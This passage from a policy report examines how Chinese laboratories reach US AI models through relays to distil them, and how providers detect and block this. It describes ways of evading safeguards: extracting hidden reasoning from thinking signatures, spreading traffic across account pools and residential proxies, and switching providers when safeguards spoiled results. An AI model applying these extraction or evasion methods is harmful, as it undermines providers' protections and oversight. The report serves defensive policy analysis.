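Other measures show a longer lag. In October, Barry compared models' cybersecurity abilities for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on private tests than on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests.

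| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks, undated (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, undated (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

All five compare open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese laboratories make the best open-weight models, so the figures are a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries. However, they would not reflect a better model that a Chinese company had not released.

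A few months' lead matters little to someone building a website, but it can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where software makers can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything comparable. The advantage is temporary. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download that model, and no provider can ban them from using it.

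Supporters of denial instead see the small gap as partly a result of access to US models. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American performance with far less computing power. If so, Raschka's three-month gap would be wider without that access. Interconnects gives the laboratories more credit, attributing Kimi K3 to Moonshot's good execution on data, algorithms and model design with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

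GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to choose between these readings. According to Anthropic, Z.AI prepared for the model's release by turning public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and collecting American models' solutions. It tried Fable first, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to another US company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3's open release makes denying Chinese developers access to US models look futile in cybersecurity, but the model may owe some of its skill to that access.

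## How can a model provider detect and block relayed traffic?

A provider can check who opens an account, where its requests come from, how it is used and what its answers reveal. Each check catches some relays, but relay operators have found ways around all of them. Anthropic therefore uses several and says no single safeguard is enough. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, calls the industry's defences necessary but insufficient.

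### Checks at sign-up

According to Qian, a customer needs a phone number, a bank card from outside China and a matching billing address to open an Anthropic account. These requirements stop someone who has only a Chinese phone and bank card. Most honest customers can meet them in a few minutes, though someone who has just moved may fail the address check. The requirements show that a customer controls a number and a card, but not who the customer is. The merchants who supply relays buy phone numbers and cards in bulk.

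Automated sign-ups can leave clearer traces. Okta, which sells sign-up and login software, studied an AI video company that offers free trials. Between June 2023 and July 2026, the company's logs recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, because fraudsters can't copy or create passkeys in bulk. It has not seen a passkey used in any sign-up fraud it tracks, though that may be partly because few services require them. Okta acknowledges that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

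Anthropic's April 2026 identity check is much stricter and requires a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity at this level. Anthropic doesn't check everyone, but signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, can trigger the check. Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. The check catches accounts opened under invented names, but honest users who are checked also have to give their ID and selfie to Persona, the company that runs it. Those without an accepted document lose access.

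The check fails if someone passes it with a forged document, or if a real person passes and then hands over the account. It also misses people whose accounts never trigger it. Qian mentions using Claude from mainland China through a VPN without being asked for identification.

Even an identity check that relays can pass raises their costs. Nobody has published the price of a recruited identity, but suppose it is $30, about the most that merchants got for a Worldcoin iris scan. To recover the cost of a $200 subscription plus the identity, a relay would have to sell about $1,640 of usage instead of about $1,430, an increase that a busy relay could absorb. But no one would pay $30 for an identity to collect a $5 free credit that resells for 70 cents. Identity checks could therefore end the trade in small free credits while barely affecting shared subscriptions.

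Large credits justify more careful checks. Okta puts Anthropic's credits for start-ups at $25,000 to $100,000, and a $100,000 credit would resell for $14,000 at the usual relay price. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for start-ups, educational accounts and security research programmes, which fraudsters exploited most often. The stricter checks may delay approval for real students and founders.

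### Keys and network addresses

Every API request includes a key, and a conventional key works until someone revokes it. Okta wants providers to replace these keys with short-lived credentials that allow only the actions the customer's software needs. A stolen credential would then soon stop working. This would do little against a relay that controls the account, because it could keep requesting new credentials. Honest developers would also have to change their code.

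The provider also sees the IP address the request came from. It can refuse requests from addresses in China and check whether other addresses have a history of fraud. Address data helped Anthropic investigate the relay that carried the orthopoxvirus application. The relay's operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used.

IP address checks work badly against residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba used such proxies, along with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Okta warns that these IP addresses often have little or no history of abuse, so blocking them is risky. A provider that blocks a home IP address may also cut off the household, while blocking data centres cuts off honest companies that run their software there.

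Providers could also share lists of known relay addresses, and Team Cymru's scan shows that someone can compile them. But ordinary companies run the same software, so a match wouldn't prove that a server sells access to barred users. A relay may also receive customers' requests on a listed server and send them to the provider from an unlisted one. The lists would need constant updating, because relays move often and the next business to rent an address may be harmless.

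### The hidden mark in Claude Code

A relay replaces the customer's address and key but normally passes on the text unchanged, so Anthropic hid a signal in the text of each Claude Code request. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, traces the feature to a version released on 2 April 2026. The program checked whether the computer was set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone. It also checked the web address it sent requests to against a list of 147 domains, including those of Chinese technology companies, AI laboratories and many relays.

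Claude Code put the results in the line that gives the model the date. If the time zone was Chinese, it changed "2026-06-30" to "2026/06/30". If it found a match with the list, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with one of three nearly identical characters. One stood for a listed Chinese domain, another for a link to a Chinese AI laboratory, and the third for both. Malwarebytes, a security company, notes that the line still looked like ordinary English to most people.

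The signal could identify a programmer in Shanghai who used an unmodified copy of Claude Code through a relay. It could also expose the relay's accounts, because if the relay spread that programmer's requests over ten accounts, marked text would appear in all ten.

The software developer Schmalbach found that Claude Code added the mark only when a user had changed the address it sends requests to, so people who connected directly to Anthropic were unaffected. But a Chinese student in Toronto who used Claude Code through an employer's gateway, on a laptop still set to Shanghai time, would have looked like a user in China.

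The greater damage was to users' trust in a program that reads and edits their files. Anthropic disguised the feature's code and never mentioned the feature in its release notes. Schmalbach accepts that Anthropic has good reason to look for unauthorised resale, but argues that it could have blocked unsupported routers openly or said what kind of detection it used.

The method also depended on secrecy, because users with enough skill could inspect the program on their own computers, and the relay could change the text before forwarding it. Requests from other companies' coding agents never carried the mark.

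After users published the code, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said on 1 July that it was an experiment from March to counter account resale and distillation. According to 杨, Shihipar added that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had already planned to remove the code, which it would do in the next day's release. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* attributes the removal to outrage on social media. Both explanations could be true, since public anger could have hastened a removal that Anthropic already planned. The mark was also much less useful once it was public.

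### Patterns across accounts

Relays can disguise a request's origin more easily than an account's behavior. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that reach their limits immediately, and traffic on the scale of a large company. According to the news site CyberInsider, the advisory also lists automated activity around the clock and the use of one account from several addresses.

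These signs fit the shared subscriptions that many relays depend on, but they also fit a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight or a start-up that launches a popular product on the day it opens its account.

An account's volume reveals little if a laboratory spreads its traffic across enough accounts. Anthropic's figures for four campaigns in 2026 show that volume per account varied widely.

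| Campaign | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in one day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Z.AI, over 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI, over 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages treat every account as active throughout. If Anthropic banned some along the way, the rest sent more requests. Even so, a coding agent can make six requests in a few minutes, so no sensible limit on request volume would have caught a typical Moonshot account.

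To find such a network, a provider has to link the network's accounts, which can look normal on their own. A shared payment card, requests that start and stop together, or the same unusual prompt can reveal the connection. In February, these clues helped Anthropic connect accounts to DeepSeek. Anthropic now tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them individually. It also uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities.

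Qian describes another tool, Clio, which looks for patterns across many conversations and accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Qian expects Clio to work less well against someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking requests and sends them through different accounts.

Honest customers also share cards and repeat prompts. A university class of 200 may send the same exercise to Claude within an hour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that every common distillation method has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge. For example, a company might ask Claude to explain a calculation step by step, or to grade its chatbot's answers, without training a rival model.

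Relay traffic can also lack the repetition that reveals distillation. The requests in Moonshot's row came from its own customers, who were asking about their own work. A classifier that looks for thousands of similar training questions could easily miss these requests, and could also miss those from ordinary programmers using a relay.

Some services limit this kind of analysis further by promising zero data retention, which means they don't keep customers' prompts and answers. The biology platform that Anthropic investigated used such a service to hide its content, and its customers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans in May. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later compare prompts that nobody kept. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this protection, so ending it would hurt them.

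### Why a good detector flags so many honest accounts

Relay accounts are probably a small minority, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose 1% of a provider's 10 million accounts feed relays, and a detector catches 95% of those 100,000 accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95,000 relay accounts and 99,000 others.

The detector finds 95,000 relay accounts and misses 5,000. It also flags 99,000 honest accounts, or 1% of the 9.9 million. Only 49% of the 194,000 flagged accounts feed relays, so if the provider banned all the flagged accounts, it would ban more honest customers than relay accounts.

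The result is worse for a rarer target. If only 10,000 of the accounts were distilling models, the same detector would flag 9,500 of them and wrongly flag 99,900 others, so fewer than one in eleven flagged accounts would belong to a distiller.

A second signal can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the first detector uses payment cards, the second uses the timing of requests, and both have the same error rates. If the provider acts only when both flag an account, it catches 95% of the 95,000 relay accounts that the first detector flagged, or 90,250. It also wrongly acts against 1% of the 99,000 honest accounts that the first detector flagged, or 990. About 99% of the accounts it acts against then feed relays, but it misses 9,750 relay accounts instead of 5,000.

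| When the provider acts | Relay accounts hit | Honest accounts hit | Share that feed relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags the account | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| Either of two independent detectors flags it | 99,750 | 197,010 | 34% |
| Both independent detectors flag it | 90,250 | 990 | 99% |
| Both flag it, but they share half their false alarms | 90,250 | 49,500 | 65% |
| One detector flags it and it then fails an identity check | 57,000 | 4,950 | 92% |

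Real signals are seldom fully independent. A company that runs a busy automated service is active around the clock and uses far more than a typical customer, so it may set off both detectors. In the fourth row, half of the honest accounts that the first detector flags also set off the second. Both detectors then flag 49,500 honest customers, 50 times as many as if the detectors were independent. A payment card and a request's timing are therefore a better pair of signals than two measures of heavy use.

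The last row uses invented failure rates for an identity check: 60% for relay accounts and 5% for honest ones. A test this weak still works well on accounts that already look suspicious, but giving it to all 10 million accounts would shut out 495,000 honest customers to catch 60,000 relay accounts. That would be a reason for Anthropic to reserve its identity check for accounts that show signs of abuse.

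No provider has published its detector's error rates or the true share of its accounts that are relays. A count of banned accounts doesn't give either number, because it leaves out relays the provider missed and may include honest customers who never appealed.

### Protecting the answers

A provider can also make its answers less useful for training without first identifying the relay. Claude's full reasoning is especially valuable to a rival laboratory, so Anthropic gives customers a summary instead. It also returns a reference, called a thinking signature, that lets its servers find the full reasoning when the conversation continues. Withholding the full reasoning makes every collected answer less valuable, including those in the logs that relays sell. It also prevents honest developers from reading that reasoning when they want to know why an answer is wrong.

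Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn these references back into full reasoning. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, but it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning. This blocks a common extraction method, but it may inconvenience developers whose software shortens long conversations by editing earlier messages.

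*The Distillation Game* found that summaries also don't make distillation useless. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected, and found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a provider can't prevent the transfer of those abilities just by blocking dangerous questions.

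The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more controversial defence in which a provider subtly alters its answers when it suspects distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning, follow a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. CyberInsider adds that it could send the requests to a weaker model. The agencies advise against telling the suspected distiller, because the distiller could then switch to another account, but they want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

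The secrecy makes false alarms more harmful. Honest customers can appeal the loss of an account, but they may never find out why their answers got worse. The single detector above would affect 99,000 honest accounts. CyberInsider reports that the agencies recommend degraded answers for high-confidence cases, and using the independent pair of detectors would reduce the number to 990. SecureWorld points out that any heavy user might now reasonably wonder whether the provider is degrading their answers.

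Some laboratories already test collected answers for signs of such interference. The interference would also make audits of relays harder to interpret. If a relay's "Opus" does badly on a test, the relay may have substituted a cheaper model, or Anthropic may have recognised the account and supplied a weaker answer.

Unlike these defences, marking lets a provider look for its own text in a rival's model after training. One method is a statistical watermark. A secret key divides possible words into two groups, and the model slightly favours one group when several words would do. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured words appear.

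Suppose unmarked text uses favoured words 50% of the time and marked text uses them 52% of the time. In 10,000 words, that is 5,200 favoured words instead of 5,000. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of about 50, so an excess of 200 is strong evidence of the mark. A student model trained partly on this text might pick up a fainter preference, say 50.5%. For equally strong evidence, the provider would need about 160,000 words from the student, an amount that is easy to collect from a public model.

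A watermark does little harm to honest users if the preference is slight, but it can fail. A laboratory may rewrite the answers or mix them with enough other text to remove the preference. Code is harder to mark than prose because often only one next symbol is correct. Finding the watermark in a laboratory's model also wouldn't show how the laboratory got the text, since people post Claude's answers on public websites. The evidence that Anthropic cited against the three laboratories in February did not include a watermark in their models.

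### What companies gain by sharing information

Several defences work better when companies share information. A provider might see only a suspicious prompt, while a cloud company that resells its models sees that the same card paid for 40 new accounts. These signals come from different kinds of data, so they are less likely to both be wrong than two signals from one company's logs.

Companies that share records can also learn what a campaign is for. In Z.AI's campaign to collect hacking skills, Anthropic had the grading requests and another US laboratory had the solutions, so neither company's records contained the whole process.

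Evidence about one relay may help a provider block several of the relay's customers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, and some of the accounts it used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A company that recognised a pool from one laboratory's traffic could warn other companies before another laboratory used it. Anthropic already shares technical indicators, such as suspicious addresses, with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities.

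The three agencies want much broader sharing, but competing laboratories have no established mechanism for it, as SecureWorld notes. The advisory also doesn't say who should organise it or what legal protection participants would need. Even when a report is made, it doesn't guarantee action. In response to Okta's warnings, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one relay seller's website but, as of mid-July, had declined to act against a second web address the seller used.

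Privacy law limits what companies can share. Under European data protection law, an internet address, email address or payment record can be personal data. Preventing fraud can be a lawful reason to share it, but companies have to limit what they share and how long they keep it. Scrambling card numbers before comparing them reduces the exposure, though a scrambled number may still be personal data if someone can link it to a person. Prompts are more sensitive because they may contain a customer's source code or medical history.

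Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a customer's address and three others block it automatically, the customer loses four services and may not know which company to contact. The customer also looks more suspicious because four companies appear to agree, but three of them copied the first, so their agreement counts as only one signal in the base-rate calculation.

Competition law is a concern because the providers are rivals. It is legally safer for them to exchange technical evidence of fraud and decide separately how to respond than to agree on which customers to refuse. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to refuse all Chinese-owned companies could look like a group boycott, and it would go beyond what OpenAI and Google currently want. A shared record therefore has to describe what an account did, such as using a stolen card, because one provider may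 lawfully serve a customer that another bars.

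## Can routers and cloud resellers be made to check their customers?

Providers can make lawful routers and cloud resellers check their customers, because those companies need a provider's permission and can lose it. Relays already work without permission, so providers can't use the threat of withdrawing it to make them check. OpenAI has tried this approach since 20 November 2026, when it began requiring intermediaries to get its approval. Its published policy doesn't say that approved intermediaries must find out where a customer is or who owns it.

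### What OpenAI's rule covers

OpenAI's usage policies require anyone who operates "a model-access intermediary platform", or any similar service that "enables third parties to directly access" OpenAI's models, to have the company review and approve the service first. An app doesn't need approval "solely because" it uses the models for its own features.

A travel website whose chatbot runs on GPT-6 Astra is therefore exempt, but the router that gives it access to the model is not. Because of the word "solely", if the website also sold its visitors keys for sending Astra any request they liked, it would need approval for that part of its business. The policy doesn't define "directly", so some cases are unclear, such as a university that gives 3,000 students access through one account.

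According to the policy's changelog, developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then switched to looking for violations after the fact. The new rule brings back advance approval, but only for intermediaries.

Once approved, an intermediary must keep its safeguards up to OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any concerns and enforce the rules consistently across its services, according to EconoTimes. 字母榜 explains the reasoning in a commentary republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Some protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the model and work whichever router forwards the request. An intermediary can weaken the others, which depend on the systems and people around the model and include monitoring, control of keys and human review.

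字母榜 takes the duty of consistent enforcement to mean that a user banned by one intermediary can't move to another. EconoTimes' wording could also mean that each company must enforce a ban across its own products, which would be much easier. A ban could apply across two routers only if both recognised the same person, who may have signed up with a different email address at each.

Neither account lists a duty to check a customer's location or owner. OpenAI may require these checks as part of its review, since a router that knowingly served customers in Shanghai would undermine the regional restriction.

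The same policy update spells out the ban on using OpenAI's models to build substitutes for them. The ban covers training on the models' answers, as well as using the models to write training tasks, score another model's work or filter data. It applies to work for someone else, "even if you do not train the resulting model", and to answers obtained through ordinary use and later supplied for training. So a router would break the rule by selling its customers' coding sessions to a rival laboratory for training.

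As of early December, two weeks after the rule took effect, there were no public reports of OpenAI approving or refusing an intermediary. OpenAI may have settled some cases in private contracts, but nobody outside the company can yet tell how strict the review is.

### One abusive user among 500

OpenAI's main tool for telling an intermediary's users apart is the safety identifier, a fixed code for each user that the intermediary attaches to that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the code by hashing the user's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same output and is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can see that two requests came from one person without learning that person's name.

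Suppose a router has 500 users behind one key, and each sends 40 requests a day to GPT-5. One of them asks for help with a chemical weapon in ten requests a day. OpenAI's filter catches all ten, but it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 harmless requests, which adds about ten flags a day from other users.

Without identifiers, OpenAI sees a single customer that sends 20,000 requests a day, of which 20 look dangerous. It can't tell whether those 20 come from one person or from twenty. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a customer organisation repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. Unless the router finds the culprit in its own records before the deadline, its 499 other users lose access too.

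With identifiers, OpenAI sees ten flagged requests with the same code and about ten more scattered among other users. It can block that code without blocking the other users. The router can look up the code in its records and close the account.

| What the router sends | What OpenAI sees each day | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 20 flagged requests from one organisation | All 500 users |
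| One code for each user | 10 flagged requests from one code, about 10 from others | The abusive user |
| A new code for every request | 20 flagged requests from 20 apparent users | All 500 users, if the flags continue |

Identifiers also help detect misuse that no single request reveals. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. If both conversations carry the same identifier, OpenAI has reason to look more closely. On a shared key without identifiers, the two questions could just as well come from a student and a system administrator.

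The system has gaps even when the router is honest. A blocked user can open a new account and get a new code, so OpenAI asks its customers to have controls against this. OpenAI also can't currently unblock an individual code, so a user it blocked by mistake would need a new one from the router, just as someone evading a justified block would.

Identifiers are also voluntary. OpenAI recommends them in its documentation and could make them a condition of approval. Customers already have a reason to use them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation sends no identifiers, OpenAI can respond to suspected hacking by temporarily suspending the whole organisation's access to some models. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

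Identifiers do less to enforce regional restrictions, because they distinguish users without showing where they are. A programmer in Shanghai and one in Chicago would each appear to OpenAI as a string of letters and numbers. Only the router has the payment records and IP addresses to tell which one is in China, and OpenAI has to trust it to check. OpenAI's documentation also describes blocking identifiers for biological, chemical and hacking risks, but doesn't mention location or distillation.

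A relay could send identifiers too, but it has little reason to send accurate ones. It could give 300 customers the same code, and OpenAI would have no list of the relay's real customers to check against.

### Anthropic, Google and the clouds

Anthropic allows resale only with its express approval. Its commercial terms also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". Anthropic can therefore ask a router what it is doing with Claude and treat a refusal as a breach. The clause concerns the customer's own identity and doesn't require a router to collect proof of identity from each of its users.

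As of November, OpenAI's new rule is based on what a company does with its access, while Anthropic's regional policy is based on who controls the company. A router in Singapore that is 60% Chinese-owned could apply to OpenAI and might succeed. Anthropic would refuse it, however carefully the router checked its customers.

Anthropic's reason for the ownership test is arguably stronger for a router than for most businesses. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A router could hand over more than an ordinary company because it handles the prompts of all its customers, not just its own.

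Anthropic (2024) published separate terms for customers who use Claude through Google Cloud. The terms let customers and their users use Claude only in regions that Anthropic supports, and forbid them to train competing models without its approval or to help anyone else try. Buying from Google therefore doesn't exempt a company from Anthropic's regional rule. But the rule binds the customer, and Google holds the billing records that could show a breach.

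Google is less strict and sells to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore. A router that offers all three companies' models therefore has to apply the strictest company's rules to every customer or decide which models each customer may use. For example, a Chinese-owned design studio in Singapore might be allowed to use Gemini but not Claude on the same account.

A chain of several companies doesn't have to hide the end user from the provider. The web hosting company Vercel runs a lawful gateway that passes on a code for each user, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. OpenAI's models receive the code even when Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud serves them, and Claude receives it through Google's and Amazon's clouds. If one provider fails and Vercel switches to another, the code goes with the request. Google's Gemini models aren't on Vercel's list of those that receive it.

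### What OpenRouter knows

字母榜 considers OpenRouter the router best placed to get OpenAI's approval. OpenRouter's size makes it a useful test of what a lawful intermediary could check. The same commentary cites the investment firm a16z's figure of more than five million developers, and puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at over $50 million. If all of that revenue came from its 5.5% fee, customers were buying at least $900 million of credit a year, or about $180 each.

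Investors valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May 2026. In August, the payments company Stripe announced that it would buy OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion. OpenRouter said its product, mission and existing commitments would not change. The deal could make it easier to check OpenRouter's customers, because payments companies already have to identify the businesses whose money they handle.

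OpenRouter can use its sign-up, payment and connection records to spot an account that pays with a Chinese card or connects from Shanghai, but not a Chinese developer who connects through a server in Singapore and pays with a foreign card.

OpenRouter also has limited knowledge of who uses the service through its business customers. Its *Terms of Service Enterprise* lets an administrator at the customer add colleagues and set spending limits, so OpenRouter has a record of those users. But the same terms let the customer use the service in its own products. A shop that builds an assistant this way might have 50,000 visitors, none of whom has an OpenRouter account.

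OpenRouter's customers agree by contract not to let their own users or customers get around restrictions on certain models. According to ConductAtlas, the clause mistakenly read "will now allow" instead of "will not allow" until OpenRouter corrected it.

A router's business customer could itself be a relay. Okta reports that more sophisticated proxy services may use gateways such as OpenRouter to reach many models and to keep running when they lose accounts. OpenRouter would see such a service as a single high-volume, paying customer, and would have as much trouble identifying the service's customers as OpenAI has identifying OpenRouter's.

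OpenRouter has shown it can act quickly against its suppliers. It dropped three hosting companies in November, notified all potentially affected customers and began adapting the researchers' tests for its own use, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Customers are harder to police than suppliers, because OpenRouter knows the names of its roughly 80 model suppliers and outside researchers had already found the evidence in this case.

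### The 2024 cloud proposal

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to require cloud companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. The rule was based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers, and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

An American cloud company would have had to record each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and use this to determine whether the customer was foreign. It would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. Its foreign resellers would have had to make the same checks, and the American company would have been responsible for ensuring that they did. It would also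 have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. The rule probably would not have covered ordinary API access anyway. The draft applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends questions to Claude can't install anything on Anthropic's servers.

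The proposal required more identity information than OpenAI's rule but restricted access less. A firm in Dubai with a 40% Chinese shareholder would have had to name that shareholder, but could still have rented the servers. OpenAI's rule, as published, doesn't specify what details a router must collect, but it lets OpenAI refuse the router altogether. The proposal would also have had the force of law, whereas a router that breaks OpenAI's rule mainly risks losing its access.

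### How banks handle their clients' clients

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A small bank in Kenya that needs to make dollar payments can open an account with a bank in New York and send its customers' payments through it. American law requires the New York bank to examine the Kenyan bank, including its owners, business and controls against money laundering. It doesn't generally require the New York bank to identify every customer of the Kenyan bank.

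The rules are tighter when the Kenyan bank's customers can draw on the New York account themselves. International standards then expect the New York bank to make sure that the Kenyan bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. A router is closer to this arrangement, because its customers write the requests that the model answers. Under a comparable rule for AI, OpenAI would make sure that OpenRouter had checked its customers, and could ask about a particular one. OpenRouter would not have to give OpenAI a full list of their names.

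American banks also cannot open accounts for "shell banks", which have no physical presence in any country. A similar ban would exclude most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, because their operators weren't open about who they were.

When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API, the consultant Sean McHale likened it to the know-your-customer requirements for cryptocurrency businesses. He called it a way to provide some regulation "without creating a completely new system of checks and records", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). But verifying the organisation identifies only the router, not its 500 users.

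Banking also has an outside supervisor, which model access lacks. A regulator can fine the New York bank for accepting poor answers from the Kenyan one, but OpenAI is accountable mainly to itself if it approves a careless router.

### Who would ignore the rule, and who would gain from it

An operator who runs a relay on a pool of stolen accounts won't apply for approval. The relay already breaks the terms on resale and regional access, and adding another term wouldn't cut off its access to the model, so the provider would still have to detect it.

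The rule could still make enforcement simpler once OpenAI has found a suspicious account. OpenAI now only needs to show that the account gives outsiders direct access without approval, not that the people behind it are in China or distilling its models. The rule also puts pressure on ventures with a public name, such as b.ai and EasyRouter, which can't disappear and return under another address as easily as a small relay can. If approved routers check their business customers properly, relays also lose one of their more reliable sources of supply. The effect depends on how many relays buy from lawful routers, and nobody has published a figure.

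OpenAI probably chose approval because it gives some control over the part of the market it can reach. 字母榜 thinks OpenAI could easily eliminate the relays but tolerates them because they are useful. That seems unlikely, because operators banned by Anthropic have returned within days.

Approval could protect large routers from new competitors, as 字母榜 also points out. The cost of checking customers and investigating abuse doesn't fall much for smaller businesses. If it came to $200,000 a year, that would be about 0.4% of OpenRouter's revenue. A new router that sold $2 million of credit at the same 5.5% fee would earn only $110,000 and couldn't afford it. OpenAI could reduce this advantage by asking less of small routers, or of routers whose customers bring their own OpenAI accounts, since it can already check those customers itself. Its policy doesn't mention either exception.

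Customer checks also reduce honest users' privacy. Some people, such as lawyers with sensitive cases or journalists in countries that monitor the press, have good reasons not to tell an American company who they are. A hashed identifier keeps their names from OpenAI, but it links everything they ask through that router, and someone with a list of email addresses may be able to hash them and look for a match. 字母榜 expects that b.ai will have to change its anonymous service or give up GPT.

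OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a system that looks for misuse without staff reading customers' text. It processes the content automatically and sends the company only a narrow signal about the type of activity. Staff don't see the text even when the system flags it, though customers may choose to share it in an appeal. If the signal were combined with user identifiers, OpenAI could learn that user 4821 of a certain router seems to be planning a cyberattack, but only the router could find out who that is. The router still has to know its customers, so people who distrust the router gain nothing.

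OpenAI has a commercial interest in approving routers. Relays undercut its prices, and distillation helps its competitors. Lawful routers also threaten it by making it easy for customers to switch to Claude or Gemini. Approval gives it power over companies that also sell its rivals' models. 字母榜 adds, partly as speculation, that approved routers will take on small and risky customers, pay to monitor them and report distillation, while OpenAI still gets paid for the tokens.

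The same checks that protect revenue can stop someone who wants help with a weapon, so a commercial motive doesn't make the safety purpose false. According to 字母榜, OpenAI has promised to base its decisions on documented conduct and risk, to act consistently and proportionately, and to reconsider a restriction if the restricted company improves its safeguards. It hasn't explained how. Its first decisions will help show whether it keeps this promise, particularly if it refuses a router that checks its customers well but sends many of them to Anthropic.

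## What could new US laws and enforcement add?

New laws could make distillation more costly for Chinese laboratories and give American companies stronger reasons to look for relays. They would have much less effect on a relay operator in China, whom US police can't arrest and who can reopen under another name.

Opinions differ on whether new laws are needed. Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao argued in the legal publication Lawfare in November 2026 that Washington already has the tools to act against the resellers, whose trade they call illegal. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law is probably not enough against state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale. Both could be right, because it is easier to show that one reseller broke the law than to stop a large campaign.

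### Charging a relay operator

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally get information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorisation. A relay that uses stolen API keys fits this description well. The law is harder to apply to a relay that buys a $200 subscription and shares it among ten programmers, because the provider accepted the account and the operator mainly broke a contract. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken this law by searching a licence-plate database for money, because his job entitled him to search it. The court left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised.

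When an account is opened with a bought identity, a real person has passed the provider's check, but someone else uses the account. According to Just Security, computer-fraud charges may fit better than trade-secret charges when people use fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions.

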